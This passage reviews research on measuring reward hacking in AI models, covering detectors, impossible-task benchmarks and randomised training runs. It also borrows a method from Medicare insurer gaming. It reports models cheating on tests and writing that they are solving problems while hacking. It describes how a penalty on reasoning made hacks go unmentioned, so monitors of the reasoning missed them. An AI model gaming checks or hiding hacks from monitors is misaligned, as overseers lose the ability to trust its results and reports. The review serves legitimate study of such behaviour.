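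In the example, the detector flags 5.8 percent of runs, and the formula recovers the true rate of about 1 percent. But the estimate is accurate only if f is, and f may change with the type of task. If no agent hacked and the real false-alarm rate were 6 percent instead of 5, the formula would give a hack rate of 1.3 percent with the reasoning available and nearly 30 percent without it.

*ImpossibleBench* tests detectors more realistically because nobody told its models to cheat. AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on repairs, which were more complex.

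Other researchers have built stricter comparisons. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, includes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one honest and one hacking, so a detector can't succeed just by recognizing the kind of task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a loophole in each of 89 programming environments and automatically records whether an agent uses it. This leaves little doubt about the hacks it finds, but an agent could still use a loophole nobody planted.

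*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) combines evidence in much the same way as the Chicago investigation. It counts a hack only if all of these hold:

- The code contains one of three known tricks.
- The solution passes a grader with loopholes.
- The solution fails a strict grader.

Showing that a solution games the test takes both a known trick in the code and a failure on the strict grader, because the code containing the trick may never run and the strict grader sometimes rejects solutions for unrelated reasons. The strict grader works like a guarded retest. Requiring a known trick as well protects honest solutions, but it misses any trick the researchers hadn't thought of.

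### A penalty that hid the evidence

Written reasoning is useful evidence only while a model has no incentive to change it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the model's safety card. Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

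During training, language about hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so measuring hacking by that language would have misleadingly shown a large improvement.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones, which a monitor of the reasoning would miss, rose from 11 to 46. On the same assumption, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so most of the 61 percent drop probably came from the model saying less about each hack.

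Training favored reasoning that didn't mention hacks, and that alone could have produced the change, even if the model never decided to hide anything. The effect on a monitor is the same whether or not the model planned it.

For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is difference-in-differences with one run on each side, so some other difference between the runs could have contributed to the drop in mentions. The penalty is still the most likely explanation, because mentions fell where training discouraged them while hacking did not decrease.

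A model's reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalizes it for mentioning hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained openly available models with and without a KL penalty. With the penalty, models learned to hack while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem. This may be because the penalty keeps both the reasoning and the answer close to what the starting model would have written, and that model's reasoning would usually have been about solving the problem.

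### Training copies under different rewards

A developer can create groups with different incentives, rather than look for existing ones, by training copies of one model with different rewards and random seeds. The copies start out identical, so there are no earlier trends to compare, and neither group was chosen for unusually good or bad scores.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran experiments of this kind with simpler systems that play arcade games, control simulated robots or navigate a grid. The wider study used 15 environments, five training algorithms and ten random seeds for each combination. Changing how often the system received rewards, and how closely the rewards matched the true objective, significantly changed how often it hacked, with a large reported effect of 1.24 standard deviations.

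Random assignment shows that the reward caused the difference, but the count of hacks may still be inaccurate. One of the study's six detectors flags a run when the ratio of proxy reward to true performance is unusual. Changing the reward function can change that ratio even if the system behaves as before, so a count that relies on this detector could rise without any extra hacking. In the runs that experts labeled, 78.4 percent of those flagged by the six detectors together were real hacks, and the detectors found 81.7 percent of the hacks. The other 13,091 runs had no expert labels, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that using the detectors' own results for those runs is circular.

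Changing the instructions to a finished model takes far fewer resources than retraining it. In *ImpossibleBench*, rewording the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting puzzles from 92 percent to 1 percent. The wording did not significantly affect scores on the ordinary puzzles, so the stricter prompt did no obvious harm to honest performance. The loosest prompt included instructions both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so some of the "cheating" under it may have been obedience. Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt left out the instruction to pass the tests.

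In another variation, models could stop and ask a human for help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Experiments like these measure how a trained model responds to its situation, but they can't show which part of its training led it to hack.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework could help separate habits that the reward directly favors from ones that spread for some other reason.

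### Ranking agents when nobody can assign the incentive

Outsiders who compare companies' finished models can't retrain them, and Medicare officials can't assign patients to insurers at random. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, propose a way to work out who is gaming most from records alone. Suppose a share d* of an insurer's members really have an illness. The insurer reports the share d that maximizes

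R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

Here R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game. In one example, the payment equals d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The best choice of d is then d* + 1/(2λ).

Insurer A has λ = 10, and 5 percent of its members are ill, so it reports 10 percent. Insurer B has λ = 30, and 12 percent of its members are ill, so it reports 13.7 percent. A exaggerates three times as much as B, even though B reports more illness. An official who sees only the reported rates can't calculate λ for either insurer, because the true rates are unknown.

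Chang and colleagues prove that the official can still rank the insurers by comparing what each would report for the same people. For B's members, A would report 17 percent and B would report 13.7 percent, so A games more. In practice, the official has to predict A's reports from A's records of similar members. The method treats the choice of insurer like a treatment in a medical trial and adjusts for differences between the insurers' members.

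In simulations with 20 agents whose patients differed a lot, auditing the seven agents ranked highest by the new method found 86 percent of the five worst offenders, compared with 52 percent for one standard method of detecting outliers. The new method had no advantage when the agents had similar patients.

The real-world test is much less convincing. Chang and colleagues treated each state as an agent and used data from 37,893 people on Medicare to rank the states by diabetes diagnoses in 2019, after allowing for demographics and 2018 diagnoses. No one knows the true ranking, so they compared theirs with 104 statistics about each state's health care. States that ranked as worse gamers tended to have more for-profit providers, as other research would suggest. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29, with a p-value of 0.036, and the next four were not significant at the 5 percent level.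 With 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five significant results.

The method also treats every difference that remains after adjustment as gaming, so if doctors in one state screened more people for diabetes, it would count the extra diagnoses as gaming. If doctors in a state overdiagnosed in both years, adjusting for the 2018 diagnoses would hide part of the gaming.

AI evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties. They can give every model the same tasks, so they don't have to predict how one model would have done on another's. If the tasks are impossible, they also know the true rate d*, which Chang and colleagues did not. It is zero, because no honest solution passes. But a model may fail an impossible task because it couldn't find a trick, so a low pass rate can reflect weakness as well as honesty. The ranking theorem assumes that only reluctance makes cheating harder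 for some agents than for others, which is doubtful when one model is a much better programmer than another.

### Few runs, and outcomes that training can move

Training a leading model costs too much to repeat many times, and results vary with the random seed. If a reward shifts hacking by 1.24 standard deviations, comparing ten runs with ten others gives a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, so the difference will usually be clear. With three runs on each side, the standard error is 0.82, and the difference will usually be hard to distinguish from chance. Small models are cheap enough to train many times, but their hacking may be only a learned habit, whereas a larger model would plan it.

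A poor choice of outcome is harder to fix with money. The words in Google's training run were a poor outcome because the penalty could change them without reducing hacking. Rates can also mislead. *Countdown-Code* (2026) divides the number of hacks by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails everything would otherwise look honest. This rate is reasonable for describing one model, but it can reverse a comparison between two. Suppose that in 100 attempts one copy of a model solves 10 problems honestly and hacks 10, while a copy trained with a different reward solves 40 honestly and hacks 20. The hacking rate among passes falls from 50 to 33 percent, although the second copy hacks twice as often. Random assignment makes the two sets of attempts comparable, but not the subsets that pass.

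A strict grader that is not used in training is a better outcome measure, provided developers don't also use it to choose between training methods. If they did, the chosen method's score would be partly luck.
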